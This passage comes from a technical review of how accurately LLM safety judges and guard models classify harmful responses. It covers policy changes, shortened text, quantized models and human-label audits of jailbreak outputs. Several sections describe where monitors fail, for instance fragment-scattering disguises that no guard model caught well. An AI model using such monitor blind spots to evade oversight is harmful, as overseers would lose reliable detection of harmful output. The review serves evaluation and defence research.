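A count of exactly zero is suspicious because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which we would expect to appear at least a few times in thousands of explanations about chemicals, weapons and other dangers. The search may have failed, or the program may not have saved all the reasoning. The published tables also cover only 3,460 of this model's 4,560 judgments. The study is reasonable evidence that notes in a prompt can shift borderline verdicts by a few points, but it is weak evidence that the reasoning contains no sign of the shift.

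### When verdicts should change but don't

To test for the opposite fault, Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges new information or new policies that should have changed some verdicts, and counted how many did change. Most of the texts being judged were user requests with human labels.

Explaining unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%, on 194 English requests that mentioned slang or events from after July 2024. Explaining local terms gave no consistent benefit on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most judges already knew the terms. Judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words. Irrelevant explanations did not noticeably lower F1, although F1 can stay the same when changes in individual verdicts cancel out.

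The judges were much less responsive to new policies. Their accuracy changed by no more than about 0.02 when they were given no policy at all. Their training had already taught them an idea of safety similar to the standard policy's, so a test with a standard policy can't show whether a judge is following the policy.

Alloula and colleagues then wrote two policies that departed from that idea. One counted every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other counted any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help. On the multilingual requests, the new policies should have changed over 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

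Two more tests suggest that the judges could understand unusual rules but had trouble overriding their training. When the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified every item correctly. The exceptions included the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya, which misclassified 15% to 45% of the harmful texts that had nothing to do with sport.

In the other test, Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the requests into class 1 or class 2. The judges then changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the new policies, and their accuracy improved. An evaluator with an unusual policy could try this, but a judge that follows new rules more readily may also follow incorrect or malicious ones.

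### How a judge can be too sensitive and too rigid

The same judge can flip some verdicts after small changes in wording and keep others after major changes in policy. It can have both faults because a flip depends on where the judge's score starts as well as how far it moves.

Suppose a judge's score is the log-odds of "unsafe" and its threshold is zero. A borderline transcript scores 0.3. Moving an exception to a different place in the policy, without changing the policy's meaning, lowers the score to −0.2 and flips the verdict from unsafe to safe. A neutral question about self-harm scores −5 because the judge learned in training that such questions are harmless. A new rule that makes any mention of self-harm unsafe raises the score only to −2, so the verdict stays "safe". The new rule moved the score six times as far as moving the exception did, but only moving the exception changed the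 verdict.

This would explain why judges respond more to explanations of unfamiliar words and to policies that don't mention safety. In both cases, training is less likely to have pushed their initial scores far from the threshold. This explanation is tentative because the experiments counted verdicts and did not measure how far the scores moved.

It could also explain why switching between Weng and colleagues' strict and lenient policies flipped so many verdicts, while Alloula and colleagues' new policies flipped so few. The strict and lenient policies gave opposite instructions for doubtful cases, which could move many borderline scores across the threshold, whereas the new policies required judges to call plainly neutral text unsafe. The studies also used different texts and judges, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

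Weng and colleagues' own data contain signs of both faults. In the strict-to-lenient test, each smaller judge read 150 clear transcripts, whose human labels were the same under both standards, and 50 ambiguous ones, whose labels differed. If the policies matched the annotators' standards, a perfect judge would change its verdict on all 50 ambiguous transcripts and none of the clear ones.

| Judge | Clear transcripts with a changed verdict (ideal: 0 of 150) | Ambiguous transcripts with a changed verdict (ideal: 50 of 50) |
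|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88 (59%) | 35 (70%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 (31%) | 17 (34%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 102 (68%) | 39 (78%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 (30%) | 25 (50%) |

Claude Haiku changed 47 verdicts that should have stayed the same and kept 33 that should have changed. All of its flips went in the expected direction, so it got full marks for this part of the Policy Invariance Score. DeepSeek changed more of the verdicts that should have changed than Claude Haiku did, but it also changed more than twice as many of those that should have stayed the same.

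The comparison is approximate because Weng and colleagues wrote their own strict and lenient policies, which may differ from the standards the annotators used. A more precise test would have people label every transcript under the exact policies the judge receives, and would report the two error rates separately.

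## Studies of shortened text and of outputs from compressed models

There is less evidence on how judges handle shortened text and outputs from quantized models than on how they handle rewording or policy changes. No study in this section measures a safety judge's verdicts at several levels of shortening or runs the same judge at two numerical precisions. Most of the studies examine compressed chatbots and use a judge only to measure the results, so their evidence about judges comes from checks on those measurements.

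### Text with words removed

The closest thing to a graded test used a judge that assessed meaning, not safety. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) studied "caveman" prompting, which drops words to save tokens. A program removed words by part of speech, and a small language model then judged whether pairs of texts still meant the same thing. A pair passed if each text followed logically from the other.

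Adeyemi and colleagues tested this judge on 70 pairs per level that they considered equivalent. A false negative here means that the judge rejected one of these pairs, not that it missed a harmful response. The third column shows their rules applied to a sample sentence, "You should never mix bleach with ammonia".

| Level | Words kept | Sample sentence | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All except articles, prepositions, conjunctions, modal verbs and similar | You never mix bleach ammonia | 2.9% |
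| 2 | Nouns, verbs and numbers | mix bleach ammonia | 28.6% |
| 3 | Nouns and numbers | bleach ammonia | 50.0% |

These rates correspond to 2, 20 and 35 of the 70 pairs. The 95% intervals are about 1–10%, 19–40% and 39–61%, so the increase from level 1 to level 2 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Adeyemi and colleagues relied on the judge only at level 1 and treated its level 3 results as descriptive.

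Some of these "errors" may be correct, as the sample sentence shows. At level 2, a warning becomes an instruction, so a judge is right to reject the pair. A safety judge would have the same difficulty, since "unsafe" could be correct for the shortened text but wrong for the original.

In the same study, the researchers also shortened prompts given to eight general models. Some of these prompts came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, which is closer to a safety judge's task. GPT-4o's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 81.5% on the full text to 74.1%, 35.7% and 5.7% at the three levels of shortening, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 82.9% to 77.2%, 46.4% and 6.7%. Guessing would give about 50%, so at level 3 the models must usually have given no usable answer. The limit on answer length also shrank at each level, from 400 tokens to 150, which may have cut off some answers.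 If safety judges behave similarly, heavy shortening would produce many missing verdicts as well as wrong ones.

The shortened Level 1 prompts raised the total cost for three of the four hosted models, by 3% to 15%, because the models wrote longer answers. The same might happen with a judge that reasons before its verdict, though not with one that replies with a single word.

A direct test would shorten the same labelled responses to, say, 75%, 50% and 25% of their length, once by cutting off the end and once by summarising. People would relabel every version, and the experimenter would report the judge's false negative and false positive rates at each length. The shortened-response test in RAND's harness is a start, but it uses only one level of shortening.

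### Refusing less is not the same as helping more

Studies of quantized chatbots often count refusals, because a program can find them by searching for stock phrases. Abbas and colleagues tested how well such counts reflect harmful behaviour. They ran eight small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Every version responded to the same 520 harmful instructions from the AdvBench dataset in at most 64 tokens.

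The original detector looked for 30 phrases, such as "I cannot", in the first 200 characters. It found only a third of the refusals that human annotators identified in a sample. One family of models used curly apostrophes, which didn't match the straight ones in the list, and some refusals came after a long preamble. The sample deliberately included 20 responses with these features, but even with those responses excluded, the detector found only 60% of refusals. A version that handled both problems found 80% of refusals, and 80% of the responses it flagged were refusals.

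The table shows the effect of 4-bit quantization according to several measures, averaged over the eight models.

| Measure | What it counts | 16 bits | 4 bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected keyword detector | Refusals | 58.0% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| WildGuard | Refusals | 59.2% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Safe responses | 65.2% | 61.7% | −3.5 |
| Estimate based on human labels | Refusals | 63.6% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
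| Estimate based on human labels | Harmful compliance | 28.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

The models became less safe by every measure, but harmful compliance rose by little more than half as much as the detector's refusal rate fell. Abbas and colleagues split the detector's 4.7-point fall into three parts. About 2.6 points became harmful answers. Another 1.0 point became responses that neither refused nor helped, which might include a small model rambling about computer security when asked for a hacking guide. Human labellers still marked the remaining 1.1 points as refusals, but the detector no longer recognised them.

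That last part means the detector's error rates changed with quantization. Under the measurement model from earlier, a detector with constant error rates can only understate a real change, so it would have recorded a fall of less than 3.6 points. Quantization probably led the models to phrase some refusals in ways that weren't on the list.

Abbas and colleagues cite a similar result for another kind of compression. Kang Chen and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen2.5-3B's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The keyword detector recorded fewer refusals after compression, but a trained classifier did not. In their title, Chen and colleagues call the refusals that the detector missed "soft refusals". Someone using only the keyword count would have concluded that compression made the model less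 safe.

A harm classifier avoids the problem of phrasing but makes other errors. On 86 labelled responses, WildGuard caught 81.5% of the harmful or partly harmful ones, while the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 55.6%. Half of the responses Llama Guard flagged were not harmful. The 3.5-point change measured with Llama Guard was still close to the human-based estimate for refusals.

The models also differed widely around these averages. Non-refusals rose by 18.5 points in the largest SmolLM2 model and by 9.8 and 4.0 points in the two smaller ones. These three models account for 86% of the average change, while four of the other five changed by 1.2 points or less. At 8 bits, however, the largest SmolLM2 model refused 10.2 points more often than at 16 bits. Results for one precision or one model therefore do not reliably predict results for others.

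### How much the human labels can support

The human-based estimates come from only 90 labelled AdvBench responses, which Abbas and colleagues used to interpret 12,480 unlabelled ones. They divided all the responses into four groups, according to whether the keyword detector found a refusal and whether Llama Guard found harm. If $w_{c,p}$ is the share of responses at precision $p$ that fall into group $c$, and $h_c$ is the share of labelled responses in that group that people called harmful, the estimated rate of harmful compliance is

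$$\hat{\pi}_p = \sum_c w_{c,p}\, h_c$$

The group sizes vary with precision, but the method uses the same $h_c$ for every precision because the sample was too small to estimate it separately for each. The method therefore assumes that a response in a given group is equally likely to be harmful whichever version of the model wrote it.

The estimated rise depends heavily on the assumption that using 4 bits doesn't change how common harmful responses are within each group. If they were 2.6 points less common at 4 bits within every group, the rise would disappear, and if they were 2.6 points more common, it would double. The difference within groups estimated from the labels is 4.9 points, but its 95% interval runs from −23.1 to 31.0. The published interval for the rise, 1.7 to 3.5 points, is narrow only because the method assumes this difference is zero.

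The annotators also often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.38 on the four labels in the codebook and 0.425 on the simpler question of whether a response was a refusal. About half of the labelled AdvBench responses were refusals. If each annotator used the refusal label about half the time, a kappa of 0.425 means they disagreed on about 29% of responses.

The annotators disagreed a lot for a study of a 3-point effect, but that doesn't invalidate the result. Abbas and colleagues deliberately sampled responses on which the detector and Llama Guard disagreed, so the annotators would probably agree more often on ordinary responses. The annotators didn't know the precision of the model that produced each response, and mistakes that are equally common at both precisions would make a real change look smaller but wouldn't create one. However, if quantized models write more half-compliant or garbled text,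 the labels could be less reliable for those models. The published intervals don't include this uncertainty because they were calculated as if the final labels, agreed after the annotators' disagreements were settled, were correct.

The best evidence for a real effect is therefore that two different methods, WildGuard and the corrected detector, agreed on the direction of the change in refusals for all eight models. The size of the rise in harmful compliance is much less certain. Abbas and colleagues suggest labelling the responses whose outcome changed, at both precisions, which would test their main assumption directly.

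### The same comparison measured at 6 and 19 points

Judges and people can also disagree because a response stops too early. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit versions. In the main test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. Replies stopped after 128 new tokens, or roughly 100 words.

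For Qwen2.5-3B, quantization increased the share of harmful replies, but the size of the increase depended on who labelled the replies. The table's human-labelled rates for each version are calculated from the published average and difference.

| Labels | Original model | 4-bit model | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 18.0% | 24.2% | +6.2 (2.8 to 9.8) |
| Human | about 29% | about 48% | +19.4 (6.0 to 33.4) |

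The token limit explains much of this disagreement. It cut off 85% of the 4-bit model's replies. Many began with something like a refusal, started to comply, and stopped at about that point. For example, a reply might contain 110 tokens of warnings, followed by "Step 1: gather the following", and end there. The judge tended to look for harmful content in the text and found none, while the human annotator tended to count a reply that had clearly begun to provide it. The two disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that hit the limit and on 12.9% of those that ended naturally.

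It can be reasonable to judge an unfinished reply either by the text it contains or by what the model was about to write. A live filter has to detect whether the text it receives is harmful. A safety evaluation usually measures what the model would do, so a reply that was about to provide harmful instructions should count as harmful. The judge's policy should state which standard applies to unfinished text.

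This difference in standards can shrink the measured effect of quantization even if the judge treats both versions of the model alike. Kaya's figures imply that the judge caught about half of the replies that the human labels counted as harmful and wrongly flagged about 4% of the rest. The difference between those rates, Youden's J, is about 0.45, so a true rise of 19.4 points would appear as a rise of about 9. The gap between 9 and the measured 6.2 is small compared with the uncertainty in the human estimate.

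That estimate is less certain than it appears, because only 4.4 of its 19.4 points come from the pairs of replies on which the judge's verdicts differed between the two versions. The annotator labelled all 101 of these pairs. Only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 of them, and only the original was harmful in 9, which is good evidence for the direction of the effect.

Most of the rest comes from the 393 pairs in which the judge found neither reply harmful. The annotator labelled only 25 of these, so each labelled pair represents almost 16 prompts, or 2.8 percentage points. The published total is consistent with a net difference of five labelled pairs in this group, which would account for 14 points. Kaya had planned to label another 100 pairs on which the judge's verdicts matched if agreement between judge and annotator was low. Kappa was below the planned minimum of 0.60 for two of the three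 models, but the extra labelling didn't take place.

The rise is unlikely to be a side effect of the token limit. On a subset of 150 prompts, the rise measured by the judge was 4.0 points with a limit of 128 tokens and 6.0 points with a limit of 384. In only 33 pairs did both replies end naturally, and among these the rise was 6.1 points, with an interval from −6.1 to 18.2.

Abbas and colleagues also checked their shorter limit of 64 tokens by extending two models' responses to 256 tokens. At most three keyword labels changed for each combination of model and precision. This supports their refusal counts, since refusals usually come early, but it doesn't test whether harmful content appeared after the first 64 tokens.

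### Separating a real change from damaged text

A judge might mark a quantized model's replies as harmful just because quantization made the writing slightly worse. Kaya's study includes a control that makes this less likely. Quantization adds a small rounding error to each weight, so Kaya built comparison versions of the model with errors of the same size, either by shuffling the real errors or by replacing them with random noise.

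These versions predicted ordinary text about as badly as the 4-bit model did, or slightly worse, but the six versions of Qwen2.5-3B shifted the harmful rate by an average of only 0.4 points. Reversing the sign of the real errors lowered the rate by 3.0 points, and doubling them raised it by 10.7. The rise in the harmful rate therefore seems to depend on the specific rounding errors, not on a general loss of quality. The control can't rule out that those errors produce a particular style that misleads the judge, but the human labels also point to a rise.

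Quantization didn't make every model less safe. On 400 jailbreak prompts with no prewritten opening, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 10.3 points less often than the original, according to the judge. It also refused harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks 5.7 points more often, so better recognition of harm doesn't fully explain the change. Q4_K_M, a widely used 4-bit format, didn't significantly change either model's behaviour in the setting where the default 4-bit version had.

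The study also shows why a single changed verdict is weak evidence. An 8-bit version of each model had almost the same overall rate of harmful replies as the original, but the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes occurred because small rounding errors altered an early token, which changed the rest of the reply. Random generation wasn't the cause, since identical reruns of the original Qwen and Llama models produced identical text.

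### Checking one judge against another

Some researchers check their results with a second judge. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and number format, both original and quantized. In ten of them, text quality stayed about the same or improved after quantization, but refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 points. The main judge was Gemma 3 12B. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with Gemma 89.9% of the time, and its labels did not change the category of any of the ten combinations.

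The reported kappa of 0.873 is too high for a safe-or-unsafe choice, where 89.9% agreement limits kappa to about 0.80. The calculation probably pooled tasks with different labels, such as "refusal" and "compliance" in one and "truthful" and "untruthful" in another. Labels from different tasks can never match, which lowers the agreement expected by chance and raises kappa. But both judges knew which task they were doing, so the increase doesn't reflect any skill. Agreement by task, which is more informative, ranged from 73.8% on truthfulness to 98.0% on social bias, and was 91.1% on refusals of harmful requests.

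It is also unclear how much a new judge could have changed the ten categories. According to the main judge, no model's refusals changed by more than 8.2 points in the 3-bit format Q3_K_S. Yet the ten combinations include a Q3_K_S model whose refusals fell by 13.6 points. That figure must come from another measure, probably the pattern-matching program that Kadadekar ran alongside the judge. By the judge's labels, this model's change would be below the study's 10-point limit. If the categories do rely on pattern matching, replacing the judge wouldn't affect them.

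Elsewhere in the study, pattern matching and a judge gave refusal rates that differed by 65 points for a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B. Some of the recorded losses are so large that they probably reflect a real change, since the judge's results also showed falls or rises of over 50 points in two of the formats. But two language models can make the same mistakes, and Kadadekar says the next step is a human check of the cases where they disagreed.

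Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, studied models trained or instructed to shorten their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They used Llama Guard 3 to classify responses to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, and checked this judge against people. For Qwen3-8B, a training method called L1 raised the share of responses classified as unsafe from 31.2% to 41.2%.

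The audit covered 513 of Llama Guard's verdicts:

| | Humans: unsafe | Humans: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard: unsafe** | 175 | 30 |
| **Llama Guard: safe** | 20 | 288 |

Llama Guard had a false negative rate of 10.3%, a false positive rate of 9.4% and a kappa of 0.795. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with it about equally often. If Llama Guard's error rates applied to both versions of Qwen3-8B, the true rise would be about 12 points, slightly more than the measured 10.

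Zeng and colleagues don't report error rates separately for compressed and original models, so it is unknown whether Llama Guard is equally accurate on both. Measurement error could explain the whole rise only if Llama Guard's false positive rate went from 9% on the original model to about 23% on the compressed one. That would be a large change, but the audit can't exclude it, because the compressed model may have written only a few of the 513 responses. The same number of labels would have been more useful if they had been split evenly between the two models.

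Shorter text doesn't seem to explain the rise either, and how researchers shortened the reasoning appears to matter more than its length. Telling Qwen3-8B to be concise lengthened its reasoning on these requests from an average of 682 tokens to 880, and the unsafe share still rose to 37%. For another model, a method that cut the average from 1,378 tokens to 224 lowered the unsafe share from 28.5% to 24.8%.

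### Quantized judges

Researchers already use quantized judges as measuring tools. Kaya's main judge was a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B, and the second judge was also quantized. Kaya compared the main judge with human labels but not with its own full-precision version, so we can't tell how many harmful replies it missed because of quantization.

That comparison would be easier to interpret than any other test in this section because both versions of the judge would evaluate the same text under the same policy. To find out whether quantization added errors, people would need to label only the responses that received different verdicts from the two versions.

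Until someone makes the comparison for a particular judge, results from general models suggest what to look for. When Abbas and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B yes-or-no reading questions, 4-bit quantization lowered its share of "Yes" answers from 48% to 38%. Before quantization, the model ranked answers moderately well (AUROC 0.77). If a judge that answers "Yes" for "unsafe" shifted the same way, it would miss more harm, but a new threshold might prevent many of those additional misses.

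Quantization also changed how often each of their eight models chose the first option in a lettered list. The rate rose in some cases and fell in others, by as much as 11 points. An evaluator whose prompt lists "A. safe" and "B. unsafe" should therefore test a quantized judge with the options in both orders.

An 8-bit judge may change its answer when the same question is batched or padded differently. The 8-bit method that Abbas and colleagues tested, LLM.int8(), rounds the model's intermediate values as well as its weights, which can turn tiny numerical differences between batches into different answers. Rearranging which questions shared a batch changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the 8-bit models' answers, compared with at most 0.6% at 16 bits. Adding blank padding to a question changed 2.2% to 5.6% of the 8-bit models' answers. The 4-bit method rounds only the weights, and neither change affected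 more than 0.4% of its answers.

Rerunning the same batches in the same order would miss this instability. When Abbas and colleagues did this, every 8-bit answer stayed the same, so the baseline flip rate would be zero. If an experimenter then reworded some responses, their lengths and therefore the padding would change, and the experimenter could blame the wording for flips that the padding caused. Running the judge on one response at a time avoids this. If that is too slow, the baseline for an 8-bit judge should come from runs that shuffle the batches.

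## Audits of judges against human labels on red-teaming outputs

Controlled experiments change one part of a judge's input at a time, but an attack on a model can change a response's style, language and coherence at once. Researchers therefore also audit judges on real attack outputs by comparing the judges' verdicts with human labels. The results range from 90% agreement with experts to accuracy barely better than chance. Much of this variation comes from differences in which responses people labelled and what they counted as harmful.

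### Four judges and 6,642 human labels

The lowest figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which uses 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, five attack methods and responses from four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B). Two of the attack methods don't use a judge, one samples many responses and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, and one uses a judge's verdicts to improve its prompts. The paper first describes the fifth as relying on judge feedback and later as working without it.

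People rated each response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. They assessed whether the model complied, not whether the instructions it gave would work. The researchers rated 2,370 responses themselves, and hired labellers rated another 4,272. A check of 90 of the hired labellers' ratings found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

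The researchers then tested four judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. For the main comparison, they selected 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. When the models received undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have made it accurate.

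Several figures in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are inconsistent. The paper gives the number of labels as 6,642 in most places but 6,442 in one. The two batches of labels add up to 6,642, which is also the figure in the abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML. The paper also refers to four attack methods but lists five, and gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in the text but 53% in a caption.

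The paper's most important error is that it reverses the percentages of harmful and harmless responses in the dataset. It lists the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is only 22% of the 6,642 responses.

### How selection by another judge lowers accuracy

Another judge, StrongREJECT, first scored every response for harmfulness, and people labelled only those it scored above 0.5, so the labelled responses were not a random sample. The researchers did this to save money, because most attacks fail and people would otherwise have spent most of their time confirming refusals. But this selection greatly affects the measured accuracy of the other judges.

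Suppose attacks produce 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are harmful, and the first judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | First judge: unsafe | First judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans: harmful** | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| **Humans: harmless** | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| **Total** | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

People label only the 925 flagged outputs. A second judge that makes exactly the same errors as the first also flags all 925 and is correct on 450 of them, or 49%. On the full set of 10,000 outputs, it is correct about 95% of the time.

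The problem remains even when the labelled set is balanced. A judge that repeats all of StrongREJECT's verdicts calls every item in the balanced set unsafe, so its accuracy there is exactly 50%, however good it is overall. A judge with the same error rates, but whose mistakes are independent of StrongREJECT's, would score 92.5%. The audit therefore measures how well other judges can separate StrongREJECT's true positives from its false positives. Selection also tends to lower AUROC, because it removes the clear refusals that almost any judge would rank correctly.

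The first judge in the example would have a precision of 22% if about 1.5% of the outputs were harmful, which is plausible for attacks that make thousands of attempts. The 22% share of harmful responses therefore doesn't prove that StrongREJECT is a poor judge.

False negatives among the unflagged outputs remain undetected. In the example, 50 harmful outputs go unlabelled, so a second judge that caught all of them would get no credit. Labelling a small random sample of unflagged outputs would help. If people labelled 300 and found none harmful, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged outputs were harmful. In the example, that would put the first judge's sensitivity at about 83% or higher.

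The main claim, that judges perform little better than chance, is therefore true only of responses that another judge has already flagged. This is still a weakness, because a judge with independent errors would have done much better on those responses. An evaluator would gain little from using one of these four judges to double-check the responses that StrongREJECT flags.

Selection also weakens the finding that human-rated harmfulness did not rise consistently as attacks progressed. The researchers acknowledge that filtering may partly explain this result, because responses from early in an attack also had to be flagged before anyone labelled them.

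### Correcting attack success for false alarms

The audit is much stronger evidence about reported attack success rates, because these rates count the responses that a judge flags. Of the labelled responses that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful, the raters judged nearly four in five not harmful. The raters did not define harm especially narrowly, since they counted partial compliance and faulty instructions as harmful.

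To correct for false alarms, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack's responses. Suppose a judge flags a response to 80 of 100 requests under one attack and to 40 of 100 under another. If its precision is 20% on the first attack and 60% on the second, the corrected success rates are 16% and 24%, so the second attack now ranks higher.

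The paper charts its corrected rates and reports a similar reversal. In its main example, the attack that samples many responses and keeps the most harmful-looking one falls from the highest success rate to the lowest. This attack gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

Multiplying by precision suits an evaluation that stops at the first flagged response. If each flagged response to a request had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one was harmful would be 71% for five and 92% for ten. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. These figures are optimistic, because a judge's mistakes on the same request tend to be similar. Having a person check a few flagged responses would be more reliable.

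### Judges that understate attack success

Correcting an attack success rate for the judge's precision can only lower it, but some judges already report too low a rate because they miss harmful responses. The measured rate equals the true rate multiplied by sensitivity and divided by precision, so a judge overstates attack success when its precision is lower than its sensitivity and understates it when its precision is higher.

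*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges against human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. A classifier trained for the task had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a precision of 83.5%, so it would overstate attack success by about 17%. Three general models prompted to act as judges had precisions from 81% to 94% but sensitivities from only 6% to 65%. The least sensitive of them would report less than a tenth of the true attack success rate on the same responses.

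*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used a jury of three models that also erred towards "safe". The jury agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 responses, but it missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the other responses. These rates imply that about 41% of the labelled responses were successful attacks, while the jury would have reported about 33%. It missed 33% of successful attacks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity, so its verdicts would make models look safer in biology, relative to cybersecurity, than they are.

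Part of this agreement may come from the checking procedure. In a second round, reviewers relabelled only the responses where the jury and the original labels disagreed. This can correct human mistakes, but it can only raise agreement, because nobody rechecks cases where the jury and the labeller made the same mistake.

### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Evaluators without human labels might look for responses on which several judges agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests this idea with a Judge Concordance score. If $p_x$ is the share of judges that call response $x$ harmful, the score is

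$$S_{JC}(x) = 1 + p_x\log_2 p_x + (1-p_x)\log_2(1-p_x)$$

where a term counts as zero if its share is zero. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0.

A high average score across the responses to a request did not reliably mean that the judges were correct. On several requests, the judges agreed with each other almost unanimously but mostly contradicted the human labels.

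The score also doesn't correct for chance agreement, unlike kappa or alpha. Four judges that each label a random 50% of responses harmful would score 0.22 on average, while four that each label a random 10% harmful would score 0.71, solely because they use the label less often.

The researchers released two datasets from their audit. One of them, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges labeled correctly. If these came from the balanced set of 2,746, they make up 35% of it. Four judges with 55% accuracy and independent errors would produce such responses only 24% of the time, which suggests that the judges share many mistakes. When three judges were wrong, the fourth was usually wrong too, with accuracies such as 17%, 23% and 30%, so a majority vote would not have helped.

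The other dataset, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy on these was 70%, compared with 53% or 57% on all 100. Some of that improvement is probably luck, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. The balanced set has only about 27 responses per request, so picking the best 41 requests would raise accuracy by roughly 5 to 9 points even if all 100 were equally difficult. ReliableBench also leaves out the requests that judges find hardest, which may include the subtler kinds of harm.

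### Seven judges on Chinese responses

A larger audit, *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), included responses that judges would call safe as well as ones they would flag. The researchers wrote 538 risky Chinese requests and disguised them in 21 ways, such as by changing their format, language or framing. Four models answered the disguised requests, and seven guard models classified the 35,508 responses.

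About 20% of the responses were unsafe according to the reference labels. The last column, calculated from the error rates, gives the share of responses that each guard model would label unsafe. Qwen3Guard appears twice, in its strict and loose modes.

| Guard model | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Accuracy | Unsafe rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 82.7% | 23% |
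| Qwen3Guard, strict | 60.2% | 14.9% | 80.1% | 24% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 83.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 45.4% | 6.8% | 83.6% | 15% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 33.6% | 64% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 82.1% | 15% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 80.7% | 10% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 82.1% | 7% |

The reported unsafe rate for the same responses would range from 7% to 64%, depending on the guard model. Accuracy reflects little of this variation. A judge that labeled every response safe would be right 80% of the time, only slightly less often than most of these models. YuFeng-XGuard's reported rate would be close to the reference rate, but only because its false alarms roughly offset the third of unsafe responses it misses.

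Two of the disguises scatter harmful content across separate pieces of text. One requires the model to extract the content from the request, and the other requires the model to write it into its response. These two disguises produced the highest rates of unsafe responses, and no guard model caught more than about a quarter of the unsafe responses to either.

Yang and colleagues also report that the guard models disagreed with the reference labels more often after the requests were disguised. That alone doesn't show that the disguises confused them, because the share of unsafe responses also rose, from about 2% to 20%. Even a judge that always said "safe" would have made more errors, since it would be wrong about every unsafe response.

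Humans checked only some of the reference labels. Three large language models labelled each response, and a fourth decided the cases on which they disagreed. Three human experts then checked samples, from 20% of the unanimous cases to 80% of those with a three-way split, and their decisions replaced the models' labels. In the unchecked cases, a guard model's correct answer could count as an error if the reference label was wrong.

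Some of the apparent misses may also come from differences between the guard models' policies and the researchers' policy. Yang and colleagues count a faithful translation of a harmful statement as unsafe. In their example, a model translates a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers. The reference label and MD-Judge's verdict are both "unsafe", but YuFeng-XGuard calls the translation safe. Many safety policies would allow it. The guard models used their own recommended prompts instead of the researchers' policy, so their instructions did not include this strict rule on translations.

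### False alarms that depend on the condition

A judge's error rate can also differ between the two conditions that a study compares. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether office assistants become less safe when they remember earlier tasks. The study had no attacker, and the danger was that an assistant might, for example, put one patient's details into a reply to another. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged the replies, and a person checked 855 pairs, each with one reply written without memory and one written with it.

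| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the human | 83 of 855 (9.7%) | 177 of 855 (20.7%) |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 114 of 855 (13.3%) | 287 of 855 (33.6%) |
| Unsafe replies the judge missed | 4 of 83 (4.8%) | 2 of 177 (1.1%) |
| Safe replies the judge flagged | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |

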